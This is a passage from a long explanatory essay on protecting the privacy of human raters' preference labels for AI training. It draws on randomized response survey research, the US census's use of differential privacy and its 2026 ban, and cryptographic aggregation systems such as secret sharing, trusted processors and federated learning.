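The endorsement experiment asked people for their opinion of the state's governor and told half of them that he had campaigned for the amendment. A lower rating from that half indicated opposition to the amendment. Randomized response had the smallest error and was the most precise of the three indirect methods.

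This case is unusually relevant to preference labels because it concerns an opinion on abortion and the direct answers were badly wrong. But the researchers knew only how each county had voted, so the estimate could be right on average even if individuals answered wrongly. The practice question that Rosenfeld and colleagues asked first suggests that some did. People tossed a coin and said "yes" if it landed on heads or if they had voted in the election. Everyone in the sample had voted, yet about 8% said "no". When the interviewers then asked how the coin had landed, 65% of those who replied said heads.

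Random answers could explain some of the improvement here too. In the main question, people tossed the coin again and said "yes" if it landed on heads or if they had voted for the amendment. The researchers doubled the share of "no" answers to estimate opposition. Half of all random answers are "no", so doubling them has the same effect as counting everyone who answered at random as an opponent. If the 8% who got the practice question wrong were answering at random, about another 8% did the same but got it right by luck. Among people who were asked directly and reported a vote, about 40% said they had voted against the amendment. Random answers from 16% of people would raise that estimate to about 50%, but the randomized answers gave 63% before weighting. On these assumptions, random answering explains less than half of the improvement, and the rest seems to come from more honest answers.

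The design also gave voters much less protection than they may have thought. Opposition was the answer people wanted to hide, and only someone who had tossed tails and opposed the amendment was supposed to say "no". Anyone who followed the instructions and said "no" therefore revealed their vote to the interviewer. No finite ε describes this procedure, because a supporter who followed the instructions could never say "no". Yet the share who said "no" was close to what it would have been if everyone had answered honestly. People can evidently become more candid without a strong guarantee, perhaps because the procedure feels private.

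The Mississippi and dice-game results differ partly because of how much people hid. Direct questions missed a large share of the opposition in Mississippi, so even an imperfect method could improve on them. In the second dice game, direct questions already gave the right rate, so protection could only add errors. Concealment doesn't explain everything, though, because forced response also failed in the prediction game, where people hid a great deal.

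How researchers asked the questions may matter as much. The Mississippi interviewers explained the procedure by telephone, gave people a practice round and helped those who hesitated, whereas the dice players read the instructions on a screen. Rosenfeld and colleagues think the practice round may explain why they succeeded where an earlier telephone study of voter turnout had failed. They also asked people to keep only one question in mind, while the earlier study used chance to choose between two. These are reasonable guesses, but everyone in the Mississippi study had the practice round, so the study can't show how much difference it made.

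### Do people understand the protection?

Surveys show that many people who have used the crosswise model can follow its instructions without understanding how they work. Sagoe and colleagues collected the following results.

| Respondents | Understanding | Trust in the protection |
|---|---|---|
| 1,740 female high school students in Iran | 72% rated their understanding high or very high | 67% had high or very high trust |
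| 1,644 university students in Iran | 40% said they understood fully, 22% little or not at all | 34% trusted it fully, 26% little or not at all |
| 1,008 university students in Switzerland | 62% understood the technique | 67% thought it protected their privacy |
| 256 people in Germany | 63% said they understood fully, 16% not at all | 84% thought it protected their privacy |

Among the Swiss students, 97% applied the technique correctly, although only 62% understood it. Figures for understanding are mostly based on people's own judgements, so they may be too high. In both Iranian studies, people who understood the method better also trusted it more. A study of 401 German high school students found no such link, and interviews with 20 academics found no connection between understanding the method and being honest. A clearer explanation may therefore reduce mistakes without making people more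 candid.

People can also understand the instructions but refuse to follow them. Walzenbach and Hinz describe studies in which "innocent" respondents would not say "yes" when the coin or die told them to, because they didn't want to appear guilty. In Höglinger and Jann's forced-response group, so many people said "no" against instructions that the formula produced a negative cheating rate for honest players.

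Flipping the label in Dana's browser would avoid this problem and remove the main source of false positives in the survey studies, but she would no longer control the randomization herself. Walzenbach and Hinz point out that respondents have to trust a web survey not to manipulate or store its random numbers. Dana may answer less honestly with a stronger guarantee that she can't check than with the weaker protection that Mississippi voters controlled themselves.

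To study how to explain privacy guarantees, Bullek, Garboski and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Understanding Differential Privacy*, had people answer sensitive questions using spinners that added different amounts of randomness. Most people preferred the spinner with the strongest protection, but some chose the weakest because giving a random answer felt like lying. That objection might be weaker if software randomized the answers, though raters might then object to a company recording a choice they didn't make.

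Explanations of differential privacy work better when they describe what could happen to a person's data. *Towards Effective Differential Privacy Communication for Users' Data Sharing Decision and Comprehension* (Xiong, Wang and colleagues, 2020) reports four online experiments about a health app that compared explanations of the definition or process with explanations of the implications. People who read about the implications understood the protection better and were more willing to share data under the local model than under the central model, which suggests that they had grasped the difference between the two.

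In *"I need a better description"*, Cummings, Kaptchuk and Redmiles (2021) surveyed 2,424 people and found that they cared about the kinds of leak that differential privacy limits, and were more willing to share information when such leaks were less likely. But companies' public descriptions of differential privacy could mislead people, giving them inconsistent expectations about who could see their data. *Models Matter* (Smart and colleagues, 2024) found that a nutrition-style label listing the consequences of differential privacy was a promising way to set accurate expectations, and that adding a short explanation of how it works increased trust.

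People can also take ε into account if someone translates it into odds. Nanayakkara, Smart and colleagues (2023), in *What Are the Chances?*, tested three ways of explaining it to 963 people. Explanations that gave the odds worked better than examples of the system's output, and better than a standard description that left ε out. People were more willing to share their data when told about ε, and less willing as the protection weakened. A company that clearly explains a weak guarantee may therefore get fewer volunteers than if it were vague or had a strong guarantee to explain.

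All of this concerns what people understand and say they would share. Someone can agree to take part and still give a safe answer instead of an honest one.

### From admissions to preferences

Most of the survey research asks people to admit to something, and the researcher knows which answer is embarrassing. When a rater chooses between two answers about abortion, the safe choice depends on who might see it. The rater may want to hide support for abortion rights from one employer and opposition to them from another. Höglinger and Jann mention a similar problem with questions about the number of sexual partners, because social pressure can push men's and women's answers in different directions. So if raters with privacy protection choose answer A more often than unprotected raters, a developer can't assume that the protected result is more accurate.

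Researchers have also used protected questions to measure opinions, but the results are ambiguous in the same way. *Controlling social desirability bias* measured Islamophobia on a university campus with an extended version of the crosswise model. The estimate was significantly higher than with a direct question, which according to the paper could be due to either greater honesty or careless answers.

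Privacy protection may increase honesty less for preference labels than for confessions to shoplifting, because a label is easier to explain away. Some raters may also have no settled view before they see the two answers, in which case they have no hidden opinion for a better method to reveal.

Some of the survey results should still apply to raters, who can also rush through their work. Debiasing corrects only for the flips that the software makes. If 30% of raters prefer A but a fifth of all raters click at random, about 34% will choose A before any flips, and debiasing will return that figure instead of 30%. A shift towards an even split in the protected group could therefore mean that raters were less careful because nobody could trace their answers. Pairs in which one answer is plainly better would help to measure such carelessness, as the questions about Chagas disease did for the crosswise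 model.

Höglinger and Jann asked each person four sensitive questions, and no study in the review by Sagoe and colleagues asked more than six, but a rater may judge hundreds of pairs. Clicking is much easier than tossing a coin for each pair, but these studies don't show whether raters would keep trusting the protection through a week of work.

A developer could adapt the Mississippi design to test whether protection makes raters more honest. The developer would recruit raters who had recently voted in a referendum on abortion, in places with published results, and ask them to choose between a chatbot answer that supports the measure and one that opposes it. Half would work under their names and half would use randomized response on their own devices. If the protected group's debiased choices were closer to the actual vote, and it judged the neutral pairs no more carelessly, that would be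 evidence of greater honesty. It would not be proof, because a person can vote for a measure and still prefer the chatbot's answer against it.

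## The record of the United States census

The best-known use of differential privacy is the 2020 US census. The Census Bureau used the central model, collecting everyone's true answers and adding noise only to the figures it published. The census therefore provides little evidence about whether protection makes people answer honestly, but much about the effects of adding noise to figures that other people depend on. In June 2026 the US government banned the practice.

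### Rebuilding records from published tables

US law forbids the Bureau to publish anything that identifies a person's or a business's data. Totals alone can still reveal that data, because someone with several overlapping totals can solve them like simultaneous equations. Cynthia Dwork, a pioneer of differential privacy, gives a small example in *An American privacy emergency* (2026), which six other researchers also signed, including John Abowd, the Bureau's former chief scientist.

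In the example, a county has two towns, North Bend and South Bend, each with one brewery and one bottling company. North Bend's brewery and South Bend's bottling company are publicly owned. Suppose the Bureau publishes these totals, with numbers invented here:

| Published total | Employees |
|---|---|
| Both companies in North Bend | 17 |
| Both companies in South Bend | 28 |
| Both breweries | 32 |
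| Both publicly owned companies | 20 |

The last two totals add up to 52, which includes North Bend's brewery twice and each of South Bend's companies once. Subtracting South Bend's 28 employees leaves 24, so North Bend's brewery has 12. Subtraction then gives the number of employees at each of the other three companies.

Bureau researchers ran a much larger attack of this kind on their own 2010 tables. They built a record of block, sex, age, race and ethnicity for each of the country's 309 million residents. Of these records, 46% matched a real one exactly, and 71% matched if age could be off by one year. The researchers then looked up the block, sex and age in commercial databases that contain names, and correctly identified 52 million people, or 17% of the population. In a 2021 court filing, Abowd estimated that an attacker with better outside data could identify up to 179 million.

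The 2010 tables already had some protection. In the censuses from 1990 to 2010, the Bureau swapped some households' records with those of similar households nearby. Mather (2026), in *Big news on disclosure avoidance*, notes that, according to the Bureau's own research, swapping was not designed to withstand reconstruction.

*The Role of Chance in the Census Bureau Database Reconstruction Experiment* (2022), by Steven Ruggles and David Van Riper, objected that the Bureau had no control group. An invented record for a 34-year-old white woman will often match somebody on a large block by chance. Ruggles and Van Riper simulated such guesses and found that chance alone would produce most of the Bureau's matches.

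Abowd and colleagues answered with a harder test in *The 2010 Census Confidentiality Protections Failed, Here's How and Why* (2023). For 70% of blocks, home to 97 million people, an attacker who groups ages into bands can prove from the tables alone that every reconstructed record is right. In those blocks, Abowd's team inferred with 95% accuracy the race and ethnicity of 3.4 million people who differed from most of their neighbours. Guessing the most common answer on the block would have been wrong for all of these people, so luck can't explain the result. It is less clear how much harm this attack could do, because someone who already knows a person's name, address and age may know their race too.

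### How the 2020 system worked

The Bureau replaced swapping with a program called the TopDown Algorithm. It counts people by characteristics such as race, ethnicity and whether they are old enough to vote, separately for the nation and for every state, county, tract (a neighbourhood of a few thousand people), block group and block. It then adds random noise to each count, which is as likely to raise it as to lower it.

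The only figures that stay exact are the total population of each state, which determines its seats in Congress, and the number of housing units and of group quarters, such as prisons and student halls, in each block.

Some of the noisy counts are negative, and the counts for a state's counties no longer add up to the state's count. To fix this, the program first finds the non-negative whole numbers closest to the noisy national counts. It then finds the closest state counts that add up to the national counts, and so on down to the blocks.

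This repair introduces a bias that the noise itself doesn't have. Suppose an area has ten blocks with no Native American residents and one block with 100. The noise adds two people to five of the empty blocks, subtracts two from the other five, and leaves the large block unchanged. Negative counts have to become zero, which raises the area's total from 100 to 110. In the closest set of counts that restores the correct total, the large block has about 98.3 people and five of the empty blocks have a third of a person each, before rounding. A group concentrated in one place therefore tends to lose a few people in the counts to places where none of its members live.

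For the tables used in redistricting, the Bureau set ε at 17.14 for data on people and 2.47 for data on housing, with a one-in-ten-billion allowance for failure. At 17.14, an observer's odds could in principle shift by a factor of 28 million. This limit covers everything the tables reveal about a person at all six levels together. The Bureau gave only about 4% of its privacy-loss allowance for people to the block counts, so those counts have stronger protection than the total suggests. The formal guarantee is still far weaker than the ε of 1 used in most of the preference-label examples.

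### How large the errors were

Christopher Kenny and colleagues made the most thorough independent check in *Evaluating Bias and Noise Induced by the U.S. Census Bureau's Privacy Protection Methods* (2024). They used two runs of the program on 2010 data and the noisy counts the Bureau had released from before the repair. The unrepaired counts were too noisy to be useful, especially for Hispanic and multiracial people. The repair removed most of that noise and made the figures about as accurate as those from swapping. The remaining errors were generally no larger than the census's other errors, which are considerable. The Bureau's follow-up survey, for example, estimated that the 2020 census undercounted Hispanic people by about 5%.

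In places with few people, though, the errors could be large relative to the population. An error of ten people is 0.01% of a city of 100,000 but 10% of a village of 100. J. Tom Mueller and Alexis Santos-Lozada (2022) compared the Bureau's test files with the published 2010 figures and found larger relative discrepancies for rural and non-white populations.

Readers of a table also can't tell which figures the noise has changed. In a comment under Dwork's article, Simon Kissane points to Kiryas Joel, a Hasidic Jewish village in New York where the 2020 tables show 17 Native Americans. He doubts they exist, but can't rule out a mistake on a form or a real Native American family. Scott Aaronson, the computer scientist who hosts the blog, agrees that absurd-looking results are a drawback of differential privacy and that its supporters could explain this better.

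Studies of redistricting disagreed about how much the noise mattered. *The use of differential privacy for census data and its impact on redistricting* (Kenny and colleagues, 2021) found that the system undercounted racially and politically mixed precincts, and that mapmakers could not reliably draw districts of equal population. *Private Numbers in Public Policy* (Aloni Cohen, Moon Duchin and colleagues, 2022) found that, in tests on reconstructed Texas data, districts still had acceptably equal populations and analysts could still detect racially polarised voting, which is central to Voting Rights Act cases.

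The difference comes partly from what they measured. A district contains many blocks, so most of the random errors cancel out, but a court that expects district populations to be equal almost to the person may still object to the error that remains. Kenny's team also used test files with an ε of about 10 for data on people, and the Bureau raised it to 17.14 before publishing the real tables. Cohen later signed Dwork's article, so he isn't neutral in the present dispute, but his redistricting study came out four years before the ban.

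Alabama sued to stop the system before the Bureau released the redistricting data. According to Michigan Public's *A Trump push to cut 'statistical noise' could mean less data* (2026), the case ended without blocking the system, and mapmakers across the country used the noisy figures. In 2025 America First Legal, a group co-founded by Trump adviser Stephen Miller, sued to force the release of new 2020 results. A court ruled that it had sued too late. Beecher Local's *Census Bureau plans 2030 count as 2020 lawsuit continues* (2026) reports that the plaintiffs dropped their challenge to differential privacy when they refiled.

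### The ban on noise

The lawsuits had not stopped the use of noise infusion, but the Commerce Department, which oversees the Bureau, prohibited it by administrative order on June 4, 2026. The order, *Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products* (2026), known as DAO 216-26, declares any use of noise infusion inconsistent with the Department's policies. It applies to all statistical products that the Census Bureau and the Bureau of Economic Analysis release. The agencies must prefer coarsening, which means publishing less detail through rounding, grouping or ranges. They may use suppression, or withholding figures, only as a last resort.

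The ban covers differential privacy as well as record swapping and synthetic data, which the Census Bureau's *Understanding the New Disclosure Avoidance Policy* (2026) also lists as noise infusion. Outside researchers who work with confidential data in the government's secure research centres may still use these methods.

The Bureau's explanation is that noise raised concerns that its statistics were "less accurate and less trustworthy". A Commerce Department spokesperson, Kristen Eichamer, told NPR that "indiscriminate use" of noise had undermined confidence in the Department's products. NPR asked for specific examples and received no reply.

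The Kiryas Joel figures support the Department's argument about trust, but its argument about accuracy is weaker. A coarsened figure may be less useful than a noisy one even if it contains no deliberate error. A planner who needs the number of five-year-olds in a town learns less from an exact count of children aged 0 to 9 than from a count of five-year-olds that is off by two. The noise also did not affect the state populations that determine seats in Congress.

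Dwork and the other signatories also argue that coarsening fails to protect people. All the totals in the brewery example are coarsened, yet together they reveal the size of every company. The example leaves out rounding, which the order also allows. If the Bureau rounded the four totals to the nearest ten, the same calculation would put North Bend's brewery at 10 employees instead of 12. Rounding can prevent an exact answer, but an attacker who knows the rule can combine many rounded figures to narrow the range. Rounding has no equivalent of ε to limit how much the range can be narrowed.

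The Bureau may have to withhold a great deal of data to make coarsening safe. The Georgetown Center for Children and Families' *Change to Census Data Processing Methods Threatens Health Policy Research* (2026) cites a Bureau simulation of the Quarterly Workforce Indicators, a set of employment statistics, in which only 10% of the figures now published could appear without noise. Abowd told NPR that most political mapmakers would probably find coarsened redistricting data unusable. In *Explaining Department Administrative Order “Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products”* (2026), the Association of Public Data Users expects the greatest losses in small places, and notes that 33 counties in Kansas have fewer than 4,000 residents. It also says that even critics of the 2020 system are worried about the order.

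The two sides also disagree about motive. Dwork and the other signatories call the order political and connect it to the Center for Renewing America, which White House budget director Russell Vought founded. They quote the center's complaint that differential privacy makes it "impossible to ascertain the status of individuals", meaning their citizenship. The complaint shows what one influential group wanted, but not why the Department acted. Bureau officials deny a political aim, according to Talking Points Memo's *Census Bureau Officials Field Questions About Politicization and Data Loss* (2026).

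### Effects up to December 2026

The first visible effect was a delay. Results from the American Community Survey (ACS), an annual survey of income, housing, health insurance and dozens of other subjects, usually appear in mid-September. On August 4, the Census Bureau (2026) announced that it had no date for the next release because it was still assessing the order. A month later, more than 100 organisations, including the American Academy of Pediatrics and the National Association of Home Builders, wrote to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick in protest. The Census Project's *Over 100 Incredibly Diverse Organizations Write to Lutnick* (2026) describes the letter as a demand to postpone the order.

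The Department did not withdraw the order, and the one-year estimates came out on October 29. The Census Bureau (2026) kept its usual population thresholds of 65,000 for the main estimates and 20,000 for a shorter set of estimates, so the order did not restrict that release to larger places. Census State Data Centers (2026) passed on a Connecticut data group's warning that the new policy could still affect the data's detail, its privacy or both.

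| Product | Position under the order |
|---|---|
| ACS one-year estimates for 2025 | Released October 29, about six weeks later than usual |
| ACS five-year estimates for 2021–2025 | Planned for January 2027 |
| ACS protection methods | Gradual change, complete by 2029 |
| Quarterly Financial Report | Returns to suppression |
| County Business Patterns | Bureau still looking for an alternative to noise |
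| Employment data based on state records | Noise continues where existing agreements with states require it |
| 2030 census | Test data for public comment in mid-2027 |

The date for the five-year estimates comes from a December 4 statement by the Census Bureau (2026). Most of the other entries come from the Bureau's August explanation of the policy. The October release is a poor test of how much detail the country will eventually lose, because the ACS will change only gradually and the Bureau may keep using internal files that already contain noise.

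Accounts conflict over what the Bureau expects to publish. After officials took questions at a statistics conference in Boston on August 2, Talking Points Memo, citing attendees' notes, reported that the Bureau would stop publishing entire datasets. *Accuracy, Access, and Confidentiality* (Hart, 2026) reports that officials said they were not discontinuing any products. Both could be partly right if the Bureau keeps every product but drops many of the tables within it.

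Senator Elizabeth Warren questioned the evidence for the order and the lack of consultation, according to Brookings' *What's the noise?* (2026). A later administration could revoke the order before the 2030 census, but the Bureau has to design and test its methods well before then. APDU also reports that the order is being used to justify removing some demographic questions from that census. If they are removed, a rule about publication will have reduced what the Bureau collects, and small groups will disappear from the data instead of appearing with some error.

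### Whether fear changes what people answer

Dwork and the other signatories predict that many people and businesses will not answer if protection is weaker. Georgetown's researchers also fear lower response and undercounts of groups such as young children. Evidence from earlier censuses suggests that such fears matter most for particular groups and questions.

In a Census Bureau survey before the 2020 census, 28% of people were very or extremely concerned that the Bureau would not keep their answers confidential. Most people answer the census anyway. Eleanor Singer and colleagues found that people with more privacy concerns were less likely to return their forms in the 1990 and 2000 censuses, but the effect was modest. A review of experiments by Singer, Dawn Von Thurn and Esther Miller (1995) found that promising confidentiality improved response when the questions were sensitive and made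 little difference otherwise.

Citizenship is the clearest case. J. David Brown and colleagues, in *Predicting the Effect of Adding a Citizenship Question to the 2020 Census* (2019), compared American Community Survey answers with government records. People listed as noncitizens in the records often skipped the citizenship question or said they were citizens. Some records were probably out of date, so not all of these answers were false, but the pattern suggests that a legal promise of confidentiality didn't make everyone candid.

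Brown and colleagues also compared the same households' response rates in the 2010 ACS, which asked about citizenship, and the 2010 census, which didn't. The drop in response from the census to the ACS was 8 percentage points larger among households that might include a noncitizen than among all-citizen households. From this they predicted that a citizenship question would reduce overall response to the 2020 census by 2.2 points. But the ACS is much longer than the census form, and its other questions may account for part of the 8-point difference.

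In 2019 the Bureau tested the citizenship question by sending about 480,000 households a form either with or without it. National response rates did not differ significantly, but the question lowered response in areas with more noncitizens, so a national average can hide an effect on the people with the most to fear from answering.

Hardy (2026) reports in *Counted* that the White House budget office is reviewing a citizenship question for the 2030 census and a plan to classify noncitizens as nonresidents. If the response rate falls in 2030, researchers will have trouble separating the effect of weaker privacy protection from the effect of these changes.

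None of this evidence shows whether noise makes people more willing to answer. The share of households that responded without a visit from a census worker was 66.5% in 2010 and 67% in 2020, but the Bureau also introduced online forms between the two censuses, and the 2020 count took place during a pandemic. Few people filling in the form would have known how the Bureau planned to protect its tables.

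### From census tables to preference labels

The law requires people to answer the census, whereas Dana can turn down rating work or skip a question. An AI developer depends much more on persuading people to take part, so the modest effects of privacy concerns on census response may understate the effects on raters. The Census Project's *May 2026 Census Project Update* describes a House spending bill that would stop the government from enforcing the requirement to answer the census. The *June 2026 Census Project Update* reports that the bill passed in committee on May 13 but had no date for a vote by the full House as of early July.

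The law also protects the true answers the Bureau holds. Other agencies can't obtain census forms for law enforcement, and courts can't order the Bureau to hand over an individual's answers. AI developers have no comparable protection for stored feedback, as OpenAI's failed attempts to withhold chat logs suggest. A company that copied the Bureau's method of adding noise would still lack the legal protection that makes central collection safer.

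A legislature can also suspend legal protection, as Congress did with census confidentiality in 1942. The historians William Seltzer and Margo Anderson found that in 1943 the Bureau gave the Secret Service the names and addresses of people of Japanese ancestry in Washington, DC. Noise in published tables would not have prevented this, because the Bureau had the true answers.

Correcting impossible values could also bias estimates from preference labels. Suppose 20 raters belong to a small religious group and four of their recorded labels favour answer A. At ε = 1, the debiased estimate of the group's support for A is −15%. A developer who changes every negative estimate to zero will, on average, overstate support for answers that the group dislikes. It is better to keep the negative values until the estimates are combined, although they look absurd in a published table.

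The Bureau's most useful example for AI developers is its openness about error. It released test files and noisy counts, so outsiders could measure the errors and dispute its conclusions. A developer could similarly train models on a public set of preference labels with and without added noise, and publish the difference in accuracy for each sensitive subject. The Bureau had planned to continue this approach, according to its *Announcing the 2030 Census Disclosure Avoidance Research Program* (2025), which invited the public to take part in research on the next system.

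Openness did not make differential privacy politically acceptable, however. The Bureau used swapping for three censuses with much less controversy, although it kept the share of swapped households secret. It published the code and the ε for differential privacy, and the method met with lawsuits and then a ban. Openness may have made the noise an easier target, but the 2020 system also changed the total populations of blocks, which swapping had left unchanged. Someone who knew how many people lived on a block could therefore see that the new figure was wrong.

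Preference labels may provoke less opposition of this kind, since nobody uses a single label to draw a voting district. But the order took effect on the day of its release, without public comment, and a company could change its privacy policy just as quickly. A company that had relied on adding noise during training would still have Dana's true labels and could use them without noise in its next model.

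## Systems that add up answers without seeing them

Cryptography lets raters submit their labels in a form that reveals the total to the company but not any one person's choice. This is a middle way between trusting a collector with the true answers, as the census does, and randomly flipping answers on each person's own device. Universities, health agencies and phone makers have run such systems for about a decade, though with simpler data than preference labels.

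### Splitting an answer between two servers

Suppose Dana and two other raters judge the abortion answers, and 1 stands for choosing A. Their labels are 1, 0 and 1. Dana's browser picks a random number from 0 to 96, say 34, and sends it to one server. It sends a second server the number that makes the two add up to her label, counting in a circle so that 97 is the same as 0 (arithmetic modulo 97). That number is 64, because 34 + 64 = 98, which counts as 1. The other two browsers do the same with their raters' labels.

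| Rater | Label | Sent to server 1 | Sent to server 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dana | 1 | 34 | 64 |
| Second rater | 0 | 80 | 17 |
| Third rater | 1 | 5 | 93 |
| Total, modulo 97 | 2 | 22 | 77 |

Each server publishes only its own total. The totals add up to 99, which is 2 modulo 97, so two of the three raters chose A. The first server learns nothing about Dana's choice from the number 34, because her browser was equally likely to pick it whatever she chose. If she had chosen B, the second server would have received 63 instead of 64.

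This technique is called secret sharing. *Prio* (2017), by Henry Corrigan-Gibbs and Dan Boneh, builds on it to gather statistics from large numbers of devices, and also makes each device prove that its answer is valid.

If the operators of the two servers compare the numbers they received, they can add 34 and 64 and recover Dana's label. Her protection therefore depends on who the operators are, and she would have very little if they were two departments of the same company. A court could also order both operators to hand over their numbers, unless they had already deleted them.

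Even honest servers can expose someone by publishing an exact total. In the example, the second rater knows that she chose B, so she can infer from a total of 2 that Dana and the third rater both chose A. A dishonest company could learn Dana's answer by mixing her label with 99 fake ones and subtracting the fakes from the total. Adding noise to the total limits both kinds of inference to a degree set by ε. No single server should choose all of the noise, because it could then subtract it. Instead, each device can add a little noise before splitting its answer.

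### Exposure alerts on phones

One of the largest uses of this design came during the COVID-19 pandemic. Phones could warn people who had been near someone infected, and health authorities wanted to know how many warnings people were getting. Apple and Google's *Exposure Notification Privacy-preserving Analytics (ENPA)* (2021) describes the system that gave them this count. Each participating phone wrote its answers as a row of zeros and ones, flipped each digit with a small probability, and split the row into two encrypted shares.

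In the United States, Apple and Google collected the encrypted shares and removed internet addresses and exact upload times before passing them to the two servers. The National Cancer Institute ran one server, and the Internet Security Research Group (ISRG), a nonprofit, ran the other. MITRE then combined the totals for the health authorities.

The phones used randomized response at ε = 8, which flips only about one answer in 3,000. This gives very weak protection if someone can see the individual answers. But the health authorities saw only totals, and the few flips in a large total are enough to hide any one person's answer. The next table gives the ε for the totals, with a one-in-100,000 chance that the guarantee fails.

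| Phones in the total | ε for each phone's report |
|---|---|
| 10,000 | 8.00 |
| 100,000 | 0.84 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.19 |
| 10,000,000 | 0.06 |

With 10,000 phones, random noise flips only about three answers, so the total gives almost no extra protection. With 100,000, it flips about 33, and the published count has a typical error of six people. Randomized response without secret sharing would have a typical error of about 370 people at a similar ε. But if the two servers colluded, everyone's protection would fall back to ε = 8.

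Geoghegan (2022), in *Exposure Notifications Private Analytics*, describes problems and near misses from when ISRG ran its server. The partners kept the two servers apart by putting one in Amazon's cloud and the other in Google's. This meant a program in Amazon's cloud had to exchange credentials four times to fetch a file from Google's, and a mistake in setting up any of the accounts involved could have undermined the privacy guarantee.

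Testing was also difficult because, by design, corrupted intermediate results look exactly like valid ones. The engineers had to build versions of the phone software with the random flips switched off. Apple and Google shut the whole alert system down on September 18, 2023, according to Wehealth's *Exposure Notifications*.

ISRG's engineers later helped write an internet standard so that organisations could run such servers without designing the connections from scratch. The standard, *Distributed Aggregation Protocol for Privacy Preserving Measurement* (Geoghegan, Patton and colleagues, 2026), was still a draft marked as work in progress when its nineteenth version was published on July 6, 2026. Shortly before the eighteenth version, someone wrote to the IETF working group developing the standard to propose restarting or continuing the final round of comments. A finished standard would make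 it easier for Dana's company to hire an independent organisation to run the second server.

### Payrolls and hospital scans

The Boston wage gap study offers some evidence that cryptography can persuade people to share data they would otherwise withhold. More than 50 of the city's largest employers had pledged pay data for a study of the gap between men's and women's wages. According to Boston University's *Calculating Gender Pay Equity*, the chief executives signed, but the plan stalled because company lawyers and human resources staff objected.

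The university then built a platform that splits each employer's payroll figures into pieces and masks them with random numbers. One round covered 156,000 employees, or 14% of the Greater Boston workforce, according to Boston University's *Addressing the Gender & Racial Wage Gaps with Data Science*. Boston University's *The Boston Women’s Workforce Council Finds a 30% Decline* (2023) reports the result of a later round. Massachusetts has since adopted the technology for pay reports required by state law, according to Boston University's *BU Data Platform Will Help Massachusetts*.

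The study had no comparison group of employers who received an ordinary promise of confidentiality, so other reasons may have helped to change the lawyers' minds. The employers also copied their figures from payroll records. A rater can give a false opinion without contradicting any record, so the study is better evidence about willingness to take part than about honesty. *PETs in Practice*, a case study by the Open Data Institute, notes that there are still few documented examples for other organisations to learn from.

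Hospitals have more often used federated learning, in which each site trains a copy of a model on its own data and sends back only the changed parameters. A server averages the copies and starts another round. In *Federated learning enables big data for rare cancer boundary detection*, Pati and colleagues (2022) trained a model this way on brain scans from 6,314 patients at 71 sites. Hospitals can sign contracts, install powerful computers and stay connected for months, which is a lot to expect of individual raters. A hospital's parameters also reflect many patients, whereas a rater's reflect only that rater's choices.

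### Sealed processors

A trusted execution environment can do more complicated calculations than addition. Google uses one to study how people use Recorder, an app that transcribes speech on its Pixel phones. *Toward provably private insights into AI use* (Lagzdin and Ramage, 2025) describes the process. If a phone's owner has agreed to help improve the app, the phone encrypts some transcripts and attaches a list of the programs that may process them. A key service in a sealed processor gives the decryption key only to those programs.

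One of the programs that receive the key is Gemma 3 4B, a small language model that sorts each transcript into a category such as "reminder" or "business meeting". Another program counts the categories and adds noise at ε = 1, and Google's staff see only the noisy counts. The code is public, and the processor produces a signed record of what it is running, so outsiders can check that no other program received the key.

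Lagzdin and Ramage call this guarantee user-level. But Cheu, Lagzdin and colleagues (2025), in *Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use*, a technical paper on the same system, explain that it covers each upload separately. If a phone contributes two uploads to the same count, the owner's total privacy loss could reach ε = 2. They plan to have the system combine each person's uploads before adding noise.

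The seal also has known weaknesses. Cheu and colleagues say their system doesn't yet protect against side channels, clues such as the length of an encrypted file, the time a program takes, or its pattern of memory reads. A more direct attack, TEE.fail, uses a device placed between the processor and its memory. SecurityWeek reports that it can extract secret keys from Intel's and AMD's sealed processors, including the AMD technology that Google uses for Recorder. With some of those keys, an attacker can run software outside the seal and still pass Nvidia's check that the software is inside. According to SC Media, neither Intel nor AMD plans to issue a fix.

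TEE.fail requires physical access to the machine, which rules out most hackers but not whoever runs the data centre. If Dana's employer, the observer she is most worried about, owns the servers, it could carry out the attack. An independent data centre would reduce that risk, much as an independent second server does for secret sharing.

Google has responded by adding a second layer. Gascón and Raykova (2026), in *Private analytics via zero-trust aggregation*, expect researchers to keep finding new side channels, so their system adds up the data while it is encrypted, inside a sealed processor. Small committees of phones hold the information needed to decrypt the noisy total. An attacker who broke into the processor would still find no individual answers in memory. Google's earlier versions of secure aggregation required phones to stay online for several rounds of messages, but this one needs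 only one message from each phone. In May 2026 Google planned to use it for SafetyCore, the Android service that warns people about unwanted content.

### From private totals to a reward model

For some preference labels, a total is all that training needs. Suppose n raters judge the same pair of answers and a of them choose A. If P(A) is the probability that the reward model gives to a person preferring A, the loss for all n labels is

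−a log P(A) − (n − a) log P(B)

The individual choices don't appear in the formula, so a company that knows only a and n can train exactly the same reward model as one that holds every label. The same is true of DPO. The servers only have to add, so they need very little computing power.

The noise is also much smaller than in the local model. Suppose 1,000 raters judge the same 200 pairs, and the company protects all of each person's labels at a total ε of 1. With a one-in-100,000 chance of failure, noise in the totals gives each win rate a typical error of about seven percentage points. Flipping each label on the device would give an error of more than 160 points, making the result useless.

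The disadvantage is that many people have to judge the same pair. Developers usually prefer to collect one label on each of many pairs, because a reward model learns more from a label on a new pair than from the thousandth label on an old one.

A company can get around this if it trains only the last layer of the reward model, as Cho and Sun did. Let x be the features of answer A minus those of answer B, and let w be the weights, so that the gap between the two rewards is w·x. Let y be 1 if the rater chose A and 0 if not. The total loss over all labels is then

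Σ log(1 + e^(w·x)) − w · Σ yx

If the company wrote the prompts and answers, it can calculate the first sum without knowing anyone's choice. The choices affect only the second sum, Σ yx, which has one number for each feature. So each device could multiply its label by the features, split the result between two servers and send it once. With about 2,000 features, as in Cho and Sun's experiments, each device would send roughly eight kilobytes to each server.

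The method needs noise because an exact sum made up of 2,000 numbers gives the company 2,000 equations. With fewer than 2,000 labels, the company can usually solve for every rater's choice, just as a reader of the brewery tables could work out each company's size. The method also keeps the features fixed, which Cho and Sun suspected was limiting their model's accuracy.

If the prompts are private as well, the company can't calculate the first sum, so training has to happen where the data is stored. *Towards Federated RLHF with Aggregated Client Preference for LLMs* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) does this with federated learning. Each person's device trains a small model, called a selector, to pick the answer that person would prefer. The server averages the selectors over 500 rounds, uses the result to label new pairs of answers, and then trains the chatbot on those pairs with DPO.

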